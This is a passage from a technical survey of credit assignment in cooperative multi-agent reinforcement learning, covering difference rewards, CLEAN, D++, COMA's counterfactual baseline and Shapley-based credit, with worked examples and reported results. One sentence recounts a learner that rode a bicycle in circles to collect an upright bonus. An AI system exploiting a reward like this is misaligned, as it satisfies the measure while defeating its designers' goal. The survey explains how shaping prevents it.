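where Vⱼ is the value of point j and δⱼ is the squared distance from it to the nearest rover, with a minimum to avoid division by zero. Removing a rover changes only the terms for the points it is nearest to, where the second-nearest rover takes over. If a point is worth 10 and the two nearest rovers are at squared distances of 2 and 5, the nearer one has a difference reward of 10/2 − 10/5 = 3. The other earns nothing from that point, however good its view, so it has a reason to look elsewhere. A reward for each rover's own observations would have paid it 2 for staying.

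Each rover senses the density of points and of other rovers in four directions, so if one rover had been absent, the others might have driven somewhere else. The calculation, however, leaves their paths unchanged.

Adrian Agogino and Tumer analysed rewards for this domain in terms of factoredness and learnability, both of which a designer can estimate by sampling before training any agents. To estimate factoredness, the designer draws random joint actions, changes one agent's action in each and records how often the credit and the team reward move in the same direction. The three-site problem is small enough to check every case, since three actions for the teammate and three pairs of actions for the agent make nine comparisons. The equal split of each site's yield agrees with G in 5 of the 9, if a change in credit with no change in G counts as a disagreement. Any difference reward with a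 fixed default agrees in all 9. The designer can estimate learnability in the same way, by redrawing the agent's own action and then its teammates' actions.

### Learning a model of the reward

When the reward has no usable formula and simulation is too slow, a model can replace the simulator. Proper and Tumer trained two small neural networks for each airport, one to predict delay and the other congestion, from the separations set at the surrounding fixes. They used 10,000 random examples from a fast simulator as training data. The networks take the actions of all the relevant agents as input, so setting one input to zero and keeping the others fixed gives an approximate difference reward with little extra computation. In a test with 395 agents, 400 airports and 14,295 flights, agents trained on this approximation performed far better than agents trained on the true team reward, G. Proper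 and Tumer also trained agents on the networks' prediction of G. These agents did almost as well as those trained on the true G, which suggests that the networks were accurate.

This approach requires someone to know how the reward breaks down by airport and to collect everyone's actions. Colby and colleagues removed both requirements. Each agent hears the value of G after every round and fits a private model Ĝᵢ that predicts it from the agent's own state and action alone. Its credit is

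D̂ᵢ = G − Ĝᵢ(default state, default action)

In a bar problem with 1,000 agents, this credit eventually performed as well as the exact difference reward and almost ten times as well as G, although it took much longer to do so. The rovers learned by an evolutionary algorithm that kept the neural networks with the most credit. With 10 rovers, this credit reached 88 per cent of the exact reward's performance and beat G by 23 per cent. With 100 rovers, it reached 79 per cent of the exact reward's performance and beat G by 49 per cent.

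The reason the method works is less clear. In the bar problem the private model is a short table, and the entry for the default action is a single number that changes slowly. Subtracting it from G lowers the credit for every action by the same amount, so it cancels none of that week's noise from the other 999 agents, whereas an exact difference reward cancels most of it. The private model acts more like a baseline. It may help by following the gradual rise in G as the whole team improves, which otherwise makes an action tried recently look better than one tried long ago. The experiments don't test this explanation.

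Colby and colleagues also tested their models in a million random states, moving one rover in each and comparing the sign of the model's output with that of the actual change in G. The signs agreed 94 per cent of the time with 10 rovers and 78 per cent with 100, and performance fell too. They see a clear relationship between agreement and performance but say its nature needs further research. Finally, they ran policies trained in simulation on five real robots, with ten people standing in as points of interest. The robots observed nine of the people in the first trial and all ten in the second. No robots ran policies trained on another reward, so the trials show that the policies work outside simulation but not how much the credit contributed.

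### CLEAN rewards and teammates' exploration

A learning agent has to try actions that look inferior, in case they turn out better. As in Claus and Boutilier's example, its teammates can't tell these experiments from randomness in the environment. Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (2015), using agents whose choices had to add up to a target. During training, the agents took 10 per cent of their actions at random. Afterward, the team scored highest when about 10 per cent of its members still acted at random, and did worse when all of them followed what they had learned, because they had adjusted to one another's random actions.

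A difference reward doesn't solve this problem, because it holds the teammates' actions fixed, including the random ones. HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, moved the exploration out of the world altogether. Under their CLEAN rewards (Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise), every agent always takes the action it currently thinks best. It then privately picks an alternative a′ and calculates

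Cᵢ = G(a′, teammates' actions) − G(actual joint action)

With 1,000 agents, CLEAN came close to the best possible score on the target problem, about five times the score of the difference reward.

The calculation requires the formula for G and everyone's actions. It also assumes that the teammates will stay put, even though they are all making the same calculation. Suppose both agents in the three-site problem are at A. Each calculates that going to B would raise the team reward from 10 to 14. If both switch, they meet at B and earn 4. Each then calculates that returning to A would raise the reward to 14, so both switch back. Colby and colleagues describe the same difficulty in large teams, where many agents change policy at once and performance drops.

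Their own version replaces the formula with a private table of the kind described above. This partly solved the problem of simultaneous switching, because the agents' tables contain different errors and so fewer agents switch in the same round. With 1,000 agents and 15 actions each, the learned version reached 94 per cent of the performance of exact CLEAN and beat the difference reward. With 25 actions or more, it also beat exact CLEAN. With 10 actions, however, a single agent's experiments did less damage, the errors in the tables mattered more, and learned CLEAN reached 78 per cent of the performance of the difference reward. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) applies the counterfactual to exploration, scoring each agent by what it alone adds to the team's exploration.

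### D++ and tasks that need several agents

Difference rewards provide no learning signal when fewer agents are present than a task needs. If a point of interest counts only when three rovers observe it together, a rover that arrives alone gets a difference reward of 0, the same as if it had stayed away. If each of three rovers independently has a 5 per cent chance of being there at a given moment, all three are there together once in 8,000 moments on average.

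Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed adding imaginary agents where the difference reward removes a real one:

D++(n) = [G(with n extra copies of the agent) − G] / n

The method increases n until some reward appears. The agent then trains on D++ or the ordinary difference reward, whichever is larger. The ordinary difference reward is larger once enough real partners are present.

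In the three-site problem, an agent alone at C has a difference reward of 0. One imaginary copy beside it would add 12 to the team reward, so D++ credits the agent with 12 for being where a partner would be useful. The table shows the first agent's credit under this rule, followed by the team reward.

| | Teammate at A | Teammate at B | Teammate at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent at A** | 0 (team 10) | 10 (team 14) | 10 (team 10) |
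| **First agent at B** | 4 (team 14) | 0 (team 4) | 4 (team 4) |
| **First agent at C** | 12 (team 10) | 12 (team 4) | 12 (team 12) |

D++ solves the problem of finding C, but here it also favors C when another action would be better for the team. An agent gets a credit of 12 for going to C whatever its teammate does, more than for either alternative, so both agents go there and the team never reaches 14. When the teammate is at A, moving from B to C raises the agent's credit from 4 to 12 but lowers the team reward from 14 to 10. The credit agrees with G in 5 of the 9 comparisons, no better than the equal split.

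Rahmattalabi and colleagues did not test for this kind of error, because every point in their experiments required several rovers, which left no solo work to neglect. They report that D++ outperformed both G and the difference reward in teams of 9 to 12 rovers, with points that needed three to six observers.

Copies of an agent are also the wrong partners when a task needs different kinds of robot. Mixed teams learned good policies in two of the original tests, but in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer report that agents using ordinary D++ failed to coordinate in their own tests. They had each agent learn which types of imaginary partner tend to produce a reward and draw mostly from those, which improved results by more than 40 per cent over choosing the type at random. Zerbel and Tumer point out in *The Power of Suggestion*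 that shaped rewards of this sort still rely on the agents finding suitable joint actions by chance.

### Adding a designer's knowledge

Designers often know something about what a good solution looks like, and paying agents for approaching it can speed up learning. It can also go wrong. In a well-known case, a program learning to ride a bicycle to a destination received a bonus for each moment it stayed upright, and it learned to ride in circles. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns the bonus

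F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts each later step. Over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

Σₜ γᵗ · [γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by riding in circles. In a team, such bonuses do not change the set of Nash equilibria, but they can affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

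*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combined potential-based reward shaping with difference rewards in two ways. The first, CaP, gives each agent the team reward G and uses the counterfactual, the team reward without that agent, as the potential. It needs no special knowledge from the designer and preserves the equilibria of G. The second, DRiP, gives each agent its difference reward plus a bonus from a potential that the designer writes by hand, and it preserves the equilibria of the difference reward.

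Those may not be the equilibria of G. Wolpert and Tumer's result for factored credit covers a single decision, where the subtracted term can't depend on what the agent does. Over several steps, an agent's early action can change where its teammates end up, and therefore the amount a later difference reward subtracts. Devlin and colleagues infer from the theory of shaping that difference rewards must alter the equilibria in some problems, and they recommend CaP to anyone who needs a guarantee that the equilibria are preserved.

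DRiP performed better in practice. In a beach version of the bar problem, with 100 agents and five stretches of sand that were each best with seven people, it converged 23.8 times as fast as the difference reward alone. However, its potential assigned each agent by number to a particular stretch, with 72 assigned to the same one, which is close to the best arrangement. With a potential that drew agents to slightly overcrowded stretches, the team did worse than with the difference reward alone.

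In the second test, four agents on a grid of 100 by 100 squares looked for points of interest near the corners. The potential revealed much less about the solution than in the first test, since it only encouraged agents to move away from the center. DRiP scored 196 per cent higher than the difference reward, which did worse here than rewarding each agent for its own observations. Four agents rarely interfered with one another in so large a space, and the main difficulty was finding anything to observe.

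## COMA: a learned critic supplies the counterfactual, 2017 to 2021

To compute a difference reward, a designer needs a formula for the team reward, a simulator that can rerun the same moment with one action changed, or a separate model of the reward. The designer usually also has to choose a default action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) proposed COMA, a method that needs none of these. It takes the counterfactual from the critic, which many policy-gradient methods train anyway. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on combat in the video game StarCraft, where an experimenter cannot replay an exact earlier moment with a different action.

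### How COMA computes credit

When deployed, each agent chooses its actions from its own history of observations and actions, which may cover only a small part of the environment. Training takes place in a simulator or laboratory, where more information is available, and a single critic receives the full state of the environment and the actions of all the agents. The critic can use information the agents lack because the agents don't need the critic after training.

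The critic's output Q(s, z) estimates the return that follows if the agents take the joint action z in state s and then continue with their current policies. Agent i's credit is

Aᵢ(s, z) = Q(s, zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Σₐ πᵢ(a | hᵢ) · Q(s, a, z₋ᵢ)

where hᵢ is the agent's own history and, as before, zᵢ is its action and z₋ᵢ is everyone else's. The first term is the estimated value of what the team did. The second is a counterfactual baseline. It averages the critic's estimates over everything agent i might have done, weighted by its current policy, while the teammates' actions stay fixed.

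For a single decision and an exact critic, this is the aristocrat utility. In longer tasks, COMA differs from the rover calculation, which left every other rover's path unchanged. COMA fixes the teammates' actions only for the current step, so an accurate critic's value for an alternative action includes how the teammates would respond to it later.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play a few episodes with their current policies. The algorithm records the states, observations, actions and team rewards.
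2. The critic trains on these records, working backwards from the end of each episode.
3. For every agent at every time step, the critic estimates the value of each action the agent could have taken, and the algorithm computes the credit from the formula.
4. The algorithm multiplies each credit by ∇ log πᵢ for the action taken, adds up the results and updates the policies. It then discards the records and starts again.

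In the second step, the critic's target is a mixture of estimates, controlled by a setting λ. Each estimate adds up the actual rewards for some number of steps and uses the critic's prediction for the rest. At λ = 0 the target uses one actual reward and then the prediction, and at λ = 1 it uses the whole observed return. Foerster and colleagues found that performance was more sensitive to λ than to any other setting, and they chose 0.8. All the agents shared one policy network, which also took each agent's identity as input so that agents could behave differently.

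### Why the self-consistency problem disappears

COMA's credit depends on the agent's current policy, as the aristocrat utility does. But COMA doesn't average credits from different policies, which is what caused the self-consistency problem. It uses each credit in a single update of the policy that produced it. In the earlier example, where the teammate stays at A and the first agent goes to B with probability p, the credit is −4p for A and 4 − 4p for B. Let the policy have one parameter in the logistic form, so that ∇ log π equals 1 − p after B and −p after A. The average update with COMA's credit is

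p · (1 − p) · (4 − 4p) + (1 − p) · (−p) · (−4p) = 4p(1 − p)

and the average update with the team reward itself is

p · (1 − p) · 14 + (1 − p) · (−p) · 10 = 4p(1 − p)

The two are equal for every p. The baseline changes whenever the policy does, but its average contribution to the update is always zero, because it doesn't depend on which action the agent took. This is the general argument for baselines, applied separately to each combination of the teammates' actions.

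The argument also holds over many time steps, unlike the guarantee for difference rewards, because COMA subtracts each baseline only from the update for the action at that step. The agents act simultaneously, so this action does not affect the state or the teammates' actions that determine the baseline.

A wrong critic can still do harm because it supplies the first term of the credit as well as the baseline, and only the baseline contributes zero on average regardless of its value. An error that is the same for all of an agent's actions cancels. If the critic's values for A and B are 13 and 17 instead of 10 and 14, the credits are still −4p and 4 − 4p. If the two values are swapped, the agent learns to go to A, and the observed rewards can correct this only by first correcting the critic.

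### The convergence lemma and its conditions

Foerster and colleagues state a lemma about convergence to a locally optimal policy. If J is the team's expected return and k counts the updates, then

lim inf ‖∇J‖ = 0 as k → ∞, with probability 1

The gradient of the expected return therefore comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. The proof first removes the baseline, which contributes nothing on average. What remains is the sum of the agents' updates, each multiplied by the same Q:

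Σᵢ ∇ log πᵢ(zᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(s, z) = ∇ log [Πᵢ πᵢ(zᵢ | hᵢ)] · Q(s, z)

The product in brackets is the probability of the joint action, so the right-hand side is the update for a single learner that controls all the agents. Konda and Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that such a learner converges.

The lemma requires the same conditions as that proof. The policy must be differentiable in its parameters. Both the policy and the critic must learn slowly enough, and the policy must learn sufficiently more slowly than the critic. The critic must train with λ = 1 and have a form compatible with the policy, which is a technical restriction on the functions it can represent. The StarCraft experiments used λ = 0.8 and an ordinary neural network, so the lemma doesn't strictly cover them. The lemma also doesn't guarantee the best policy, so the two agents in the three-site problem can still settle at C.

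Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out a further gap. The reduction to a single learner is correct only if every agent observes the full state, but COMA is meant to train agents that don't. Amato illustrates the problem with Dec-Tiger, a standard test in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agents can listen for noisy clues before opening one. A critic that receives only the state has two values, one for each position of the tiger. It assigns the same value to agents that have heard ten clues pointing to the left and agents that have heard none, even though the first group is better off. Listening then appears worthless, so the agents learn to open a door without listening first.

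Lyu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias in the update can be arbitrarily large, but they find that it matters little in tasks where the agents' observations omit little important information. They correct the bias with a critic that receives the agents' histories as well as the state. COMA's formula works unchanged with such a critic.

### One output per action

A standard critic network for discrete actions has one output per action. For a team of n agents with |U| actions each, that would mean |U|ⁿ outputs, or 9,765,625 for ten agents with five actions each. COMA's network instead takes the teammates' actions as part of its input and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated, so it needs only five outputs in this example. A single pass through the network gives all the values used in that agent's baseline.

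The algorithm repeats this pass for each agent, much as the air traffic experiments needed one extra simulation per agent. But a pass through a network takes far less computation than a simulation of American airspace, and a computer can process all the agents' passes in one batch. A network can't have a separate output for every continuous action, so Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the average from sampled actions or choosing a policy and critic that allow the average to be calculated with a formula.

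The network's input still grows linearly with the number of agents and actions. The critic also has to produce sensible values for ten million joint actions after observing only a small fraction of them, so the design relies on neural networks generalising well to the rest. In the StarCraft experiments, however, Foerster and colleagues found that the difficulty of exploring with many agents at once, rather than the critic, was the obstacle to larger teams.

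### The StarCraft experiments

Each agent controlled one unit in a small battle against an equal force run by the game's hand-written AI. In the four scenarios, each side had three marines, five marines, five wraiths, or two dragoons and three zealots. Foerster and colleagues limited each agent's view to the firing range of its weapons, which also disabled a built-in command that moves a unit towards a distant enemy and then attacks. A scripted strategy of advancing and concentrating fire on one enemy at a time won 98 per cent of the five-marine battles with a full view and 66 per cent with the limited one.

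All the agents received the same reward at each step, equal to the damage they inflicted minus half the damage they took. Each kill earned another 10 points, and a victory earned 200 plus the team's remaining health.

The experiments compared COMA with four other methods. Two used local critics, which received only one agent's history and action and predicted either V or Q. The other two used a central critic without a counterfactual baseline. One of these learned V and estimated the advantage from the reward and the change in V. The second learned both Q and V and gave every agent the same advantage, Q − V. The table shows the average percentage of battles won near the end of training, over 35 runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the last two methods.

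| Scenario | Scripted | Local V | Local Q | Central V | Central Q − V | COMA | Best COMA agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 3 | 98 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 ± 9 | 81 ± 5 | 95 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 ± 1 | 82 ± 3 | 98 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 | 65 |

The comparison between COMA and central Q − V comes closest to isolating the effect of the counterfactual baseline. COMA's win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher. The gap is larger than the margin of error for the wraiths and the mixed team, but not for either group of marines. Moving from a local Q critic to central Q − V raised the win rate more, by 13 to 27 points. Most of the improvement over local critics therefore came from giving the critic more information, and a smaller part came from the counterfactual baseline.

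Even that smaller part may not come entirely from better credit assignment. Central Q − V subtracts one learned prediction from another, so it contains the errors of both. COMA takes both terms from the same critic, so errors common to all of an agent's actions cancel. Foerster and colleagues measured win rates and did not check the credits.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* describes COMA's best agents as competitive with two central controllers that commanded all the units and had a full view. In the five-marine battles, COMA's best agents won 95 per cent, while the controllers won 99 and 100 per cent. With the mixed team, COMA's best agents won 65 per cent, while the controllers won 61 and 90 per cent. COMA's agents averaged 47 per cent with the mixed team, which was worse than the scripted strategy.

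Amato calls COMA very influential but no longer widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it. However, *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats COMA as the standard example of a counterfactual baseline and adapts its form.

### How much noise the baseline removes

Unlike a local critic, a central critic brings the teammates' randomness into each agent's update, a drawback that the win rates don't show. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, once the critics have converged, the update's variance is at least as large with a central critic as with local ones.

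Kuba and colleagues then worked out how much larger it can be. Let ε be the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any one agent's action can have, B the greatest possible length of the vector ∇ log π, and γ the discount factor. For a team of n agents, the extra variance in one agent's update is at most

no baseline: (n − 1) · (εB)² / (1 − γ²)

COMA: (εB)² / (1 − γ²)

The number of agents appears only in the first line. The effect is strongest in the earlier example of 101 agents, where the baseline that removed all the noise is the same one COMA uses.

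Both expressions are upper limits and assume a critic with no errors. COMA's limit can be high. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, one agent can undo all its teammates' mistakes with a single action, which makes ε very large.

COMA's baseline is not the one with the least variance. Subtracting the policy's average minimises the variance of the credit, but a policy-gradient learner multiplies the credit by ∇ log π, and it is the variance of the product that matters. For given actions by the teammates, the average update is the same under every permissible baseline b, so minimising the variance means minimising the average square of the update:

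Σₐ π(a) · w(a) · (Q(a) − b)², where w(a) = ‖∇ log π(a)‖²

This is a weighted sum of squared distances, and the best b is again the weighted mean, now with weights π(a) · w(a):

b* = Σₐ π(a) · w(a) · Q(a) / Σₐ π(a) · w(a)

Any other baseline has an excess variance of exactly (b − b*)² · Σₐ π(a) · w(a). Computing w from all the parameters of a neural network is expensive, since the gradient can have some ten thousand components. Kuba and colleagues therefore use the gradient with respect to the network's last layer, before the softmax function that turns its outputs into probabilities. This gives

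w(a) = 1 + Σ π² − 2π(a)

where Σ π² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the actions. Likely actions have a small w and unlikely ones a large w, because an unlikely action causes a larger change in the policy when the agent does take it. The optimal baseline therefore gives unlikely actions more weight than COMA's does.

In their numerical example, an agent has three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the optimal one is about 43.7. The variance is 1,321 with no baseline, about 1,020 with COMA's and 673 with the optimal one. (The paper gives 1,015 for COMA because of a small arithmetic slip.)

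The excess-variance formula gives COMA an upper bound of D² · Var(A), where D is the largest possible √w and Var(A) is the variance of the agent's own advantage. Without a baseline, the bound is D² · (Var(A) + V̄²), where V̄ is the average value over the agent's actions. In a large team, V̄ comes mostly from what the teammates achieved, so the added V̄² term can be very large.

But if that term is small, COMA's baseline can be worse than no baseline. *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026), a paper on training single language models, notes that subtracting the average value under the policy does not always reduce the variance, even if that value is exact. Suppose that with probability 0.9 an agent takes an action worth 1, and otherwise it takes an action worth 0. The table shows its updates under the one-parameter policy used above. The last column shows the standard deviation if the teammates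 add 10 to the value of both actions.

| Baseline | Update after likely action | Update after unlikely action | Standard deviation | With 10 from teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 3.03 |
| COMA | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Optimal | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The average update is 0.09 in every case. When the agent acts alone, the updates are eight times as variable with COMA's baseline as with no baseline, and COMA's baseline makes them more variable whenever the better action has a probability above two thirds. When the teammates contribute 10, the updates without a baseline are more than twelve times as variable as COMA's.

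Kuba and colleagues tested the optimal baseline with COMA on three easy maps from a later StarCraft benchmark, where it made training steadier and raised rewards. They also added it to a multi-agent version of PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. On one hard map, the win rate rose from zero to 90 per cent. The standard deviation of the gradient's size fell by two thirds on a map with three agents, by 40 per cent on one with 27, and by 3 to 9 per cent on simulated robots whose joints or limbs were separate agents. Kuba and colleagues say the benefit grows with the number of agents, but the three-agent map doesn't fit that pattern.

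The PPO experiments compared the optimal baseline with the ordinary state value, which ignores teammates' actions. The gains in these experiments therefore combine the effects of a counterfactual baseline and the new weights. Only the COMA experiments, on the easy maps, test the weights alone.

Lower variance doesn't guarantee faster learning either. The optimal baseline minimises variance for the current policy, but the policy keeps changing during training. According to *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), this baseline can make learning slower and less stable over a limited number of updates than the ordinary value baseline does.

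## Shapley-based credit and its price, 2019 to 2022

When both agents in the three-site problem are at site A, the team earns 10, but each agent's difference reward is 0 because the team would still earn 10 without that agent. When both are at site C, the team earns 12, but their difference rewards add up to 24 because the team would lose the whole 12 if either agent were absent. From 2019, several research groups trained agents on credit meant to add up to the team reward. They took the idea from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had proposed a rule in the early 1950s for dividing a joint profit among partners.

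### The Shapley value

An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the team reward when the agents join the team one at a time in a random order. If both agents are at site A, the first to join adds 10 and the second adds nothing. Each agent joins first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5.

In general, a coalition C is any subset of the agents, and v(C) is what its members would earn if only they took part. In a team of n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

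φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions that don't contain agent i, and |C| is the number of agents in C. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before agent i. The difference reward, with absence as the default, is the single contribution the agent makes when it arrives last.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

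- **Efficiency:** the agents' credits add up to the value of the whole team.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same credit.
- **Null player:** an agent that adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- **Additivity:** if the team reward is the sum of two rewards, an agent's credit is the sum of its credits for each.

Efficiency holds because the contributions in any one order add up to the full team's value, so their averages do too.

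| Agents at | Team reward | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| A and B | 14 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| B and B | 4 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| C and C | 12 | 12 and 12 | 6 and 6 |

### The number of coalitions

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating the team reward for every coalition of agents. A team of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten agents and about a million for twenty. Difference rewards for twenty agents need only 21 evaluations. If each evaluation took a second, the difference rewards would take 21 seconds and the exact Shapley values about twelve days.

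The usual remedy is to sample a few random orders and average the results. Each order needs at most n evaluations and gives one contribution for every agent. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. For an agent at A with its teammate, a single order gives 10 or 0, so the average has a standard error of 2.2 with five orders and 0.5 with a hundred.

Grouping identical agents can also reduce the computation. If there are two types of agent, with five agents of each type, and a coalition's value depends only on how many of each type it contains, there are 36 values to compute instead of 1,024. In most tasks, however, two agents of the same type are in different places and take different actions, so they are not interchangeable.

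Learning teams face a further difficulty because the environment rewards only the full team. A soldier outside the coalition, for example, is still on the battlefield and draws fire. Each learning method therefore has to define a coalition's value in its own way.

### Shapley Q-value

In *Shapley Q-value*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) define a coalition's value as the expected return when only its members act. They considered it difficult and unstable to learn separate values for a coalition with and without an agent, so their algorithm, SQDDPG, trains a network to output the agent's marginal contribution directly. The network receives the full environment state and all agents' actions, with zeros in place of the actions of agents outside the coalition. SQDDPG averages the output over one or more random coalitions and adjusts the agent's policy to increase this average.

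Nobody can observe a marginal contribution, so the network has no direct training target. SQDDPG relies on efficiency instead, and trains the networks to make the sum of all the credits predict the team's return:

Σᵢ Qᵢ(now) ≈ r + γ · Σᵢ Qᵢ(next)

where Qᵢ is agent i's credit and r is the team reward at this step. This checks only the total. Adding 3 to one agent's credit everywhere and subtracting 3 from another's would leave the error unchanged. The network's output for a small coalition therefore need not match what a smaller team would earn.

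SQDDPG learned faster than COMA and three other methods when three agents had to cover three targets. Sampling more coalitions sped up learning further, but one sample gave nearly the same final performance, so the other experiments used one. In the hard version of a traffic simulation, with up to 20 cars, SQDDPG avoided collisions in 87.0 per cent of episodes, compared with 85.3 per cent for COMA. It led the next-best method by 1.1 percentage points on the medium version and was half a point behind the best method on the easy one. The results have no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

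Wang and colleagues also checked the credits themselves, in a game where three predators chase one prey. The correlation between a predator's credit and its closeness to the prey was 0.32 with SQDDPG and 0.13 with COMA. They take this as evidence of fair credit. But a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and the team reward in this game depends only on the nearest predator's distance to the prey, so a predator can be close without contributing much at that moment.

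### Shapley counterfactual credits

In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) start from a central critic trained on the full team's real actions and rewards. To value a coalition, they replace its members' actions with a vector of zeros and measure how much the critic's prediction falls. A coalition's value is therefore what the team would lose without its actions, not what its members would earn alone. An accurate critic would still credit two agents at A with 5 each, because zeroing one agent's action leaves the prediction unchanged and zeroing both lowers it by 10. The members' observations stay in the input, so their "absence" is best interpreted as standing in their usual places and doing nothing for one step. Each agent then learns to predict the credit of its own actions and usually picks the one with the highest prediction.

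Unlike SQDDPG's network, this critic learns the full team's value from data. Its predictions are less certain when the input contains blank actions. If the input uses the common encoding, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, a blank action is a vector of zeros, which matches no real action and never appears in the critic's training data. For a coalition of seven in a team of eight, only one of the eight actions in the input is real.

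Li and colleagues sample five coalitions per agent at every time step. They acknowledge that this slightly violates the Shapley value's efficiency and symmetry properties. Units of the same type share part of the critic's network, which leaves less to learn but doesn't reduce the number of coalitions.

The table shows their average win rates in StarCraft II battles as percentages. The third column gives the best result among four other methods (VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and QPD), which divide the team's value among the agents in different ways.

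| Battle | COMA | Best of four others | SQDDPG | Shapley counterfactual credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 96 | 100 | 65 | 99 |
| 8 marines a side | 100 | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots a side | 45 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots a side | 15 | 90 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots a side | 3 | 80 | 1 | 90 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

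Li and colleagues attribute the gains in the last two battles to cooperation, since the zealots have to shield the stalkers. They say the result with the colossus was poor because every agent there simply needs to attack the enemy colossus first. However, the methods in the table differ in much more than how they assign credit. A separate test compared Shapley credit with a plain difference reward using the same critic, but only in the three easiest battles. Shapley credit did better in the two marine battles and had no advantage in the third, though it made results more consistent between runs. The gains in the hard battles may therefore come from some other part of the method.

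### SHAQ

*SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) defines a coalition's value as the best return its members could achieve. An agent's marginal contribution is the best its teammates could do given its action, minus the best they could do without it. The teammates therefore adapt to the agent's presence or absence, whereas a difference reward holds their actions fixed.

In the three-site problem, an agent going to A adds 10 if it joins the coalition first. If its teammate is already in the coalition, the teammate goes to B, and the team reward rises by 4, from the 10 the teammate could earn alone to 14. The credit for A is the average, (10 + 4)/2 = 7. The same calculation gives 4 for B and 1 for C.

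The algorithm itself never evaluates a coalition. Each agent's network learns a value Qᵢ for each of its actions, and training fits the equation

Σᵢ δᵢ · Qᵢ(now) ≈ r + γ · Σᵢ max Qᵢ(next)

The weight δᵢ is 1 if the agent took the action it rates highest. Otherwise, another network calculates the weight from the agent's own value and the average value of the teammates that precede it in each of ten random orders. So a "coalition" here is an average of teammates' predicted values, and the method doesn't remove any agents.

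If every weight is 1, SHAQ becomes VDN, the value-decomposition method of Sunehag and colleagues. In a battle of five marines against six, the learned weight settled at 1.10, and fixed weights near that number did worse than the learned one.

The equations also predict that all agents receive equal credit when all act optimally, whatever their roles. The Shapley axioms, however, require equal credit only for interchangeable agents, and they assign zero credit to an agent that never contributes. In a battle with three marines, the credits under optimal play were almost identical, as predicted. But VDN and two other methods not based on Shapley theory also produced nearly identical values.

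SHAQ had the highest win rates on five of six difficult StarCraft maps. It also learned to catch prey in a task where capture took two predators and lone attempts were penalized, while COMA failed. VDN did well on that task too, so SHAQ's learned weights may not explain its success. SQDDPG learned only the simplest of three StarCraft maps. Wang and colleagues think this was probably because it needs too many samples to cover the different orders in which agents can join a coalition.

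### When Shapley credit ranks actions wrongly

In the three-site problem, the additivity axiom allows the Shapley value to be computed one site at a time. Agents elsewhere add nothing to a site and receive nothing from it, and agents at the site are interchangeable, so they divide its yield equally. The Shapley value is therefore the same as the equal split, which was not factored. With its teammate at A, an agent earns 5 at A and only 4 at B, although choosing B raises the team reward from 10 to 14. Two agents at A each earn 5 for work that one could do alone, although *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, a 2025 paper on language-model teams, says that Shapley credit prevents free-riding.

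With two agents, the reason is visible in the formula. If v₁ and v₂ are what each would earn alone, the first agent's credit is

φ₁ = ½ · v₁ + ½ · (G − v₂)

The first agent's action doesn't affect v₂, so when the agent changes its action, its credit changes by half the change in G plus half the change in its solo earnings. Moving from B to A lowers G by 4 but raises the agent's solo earnings by 6, so its credit rises by 1.

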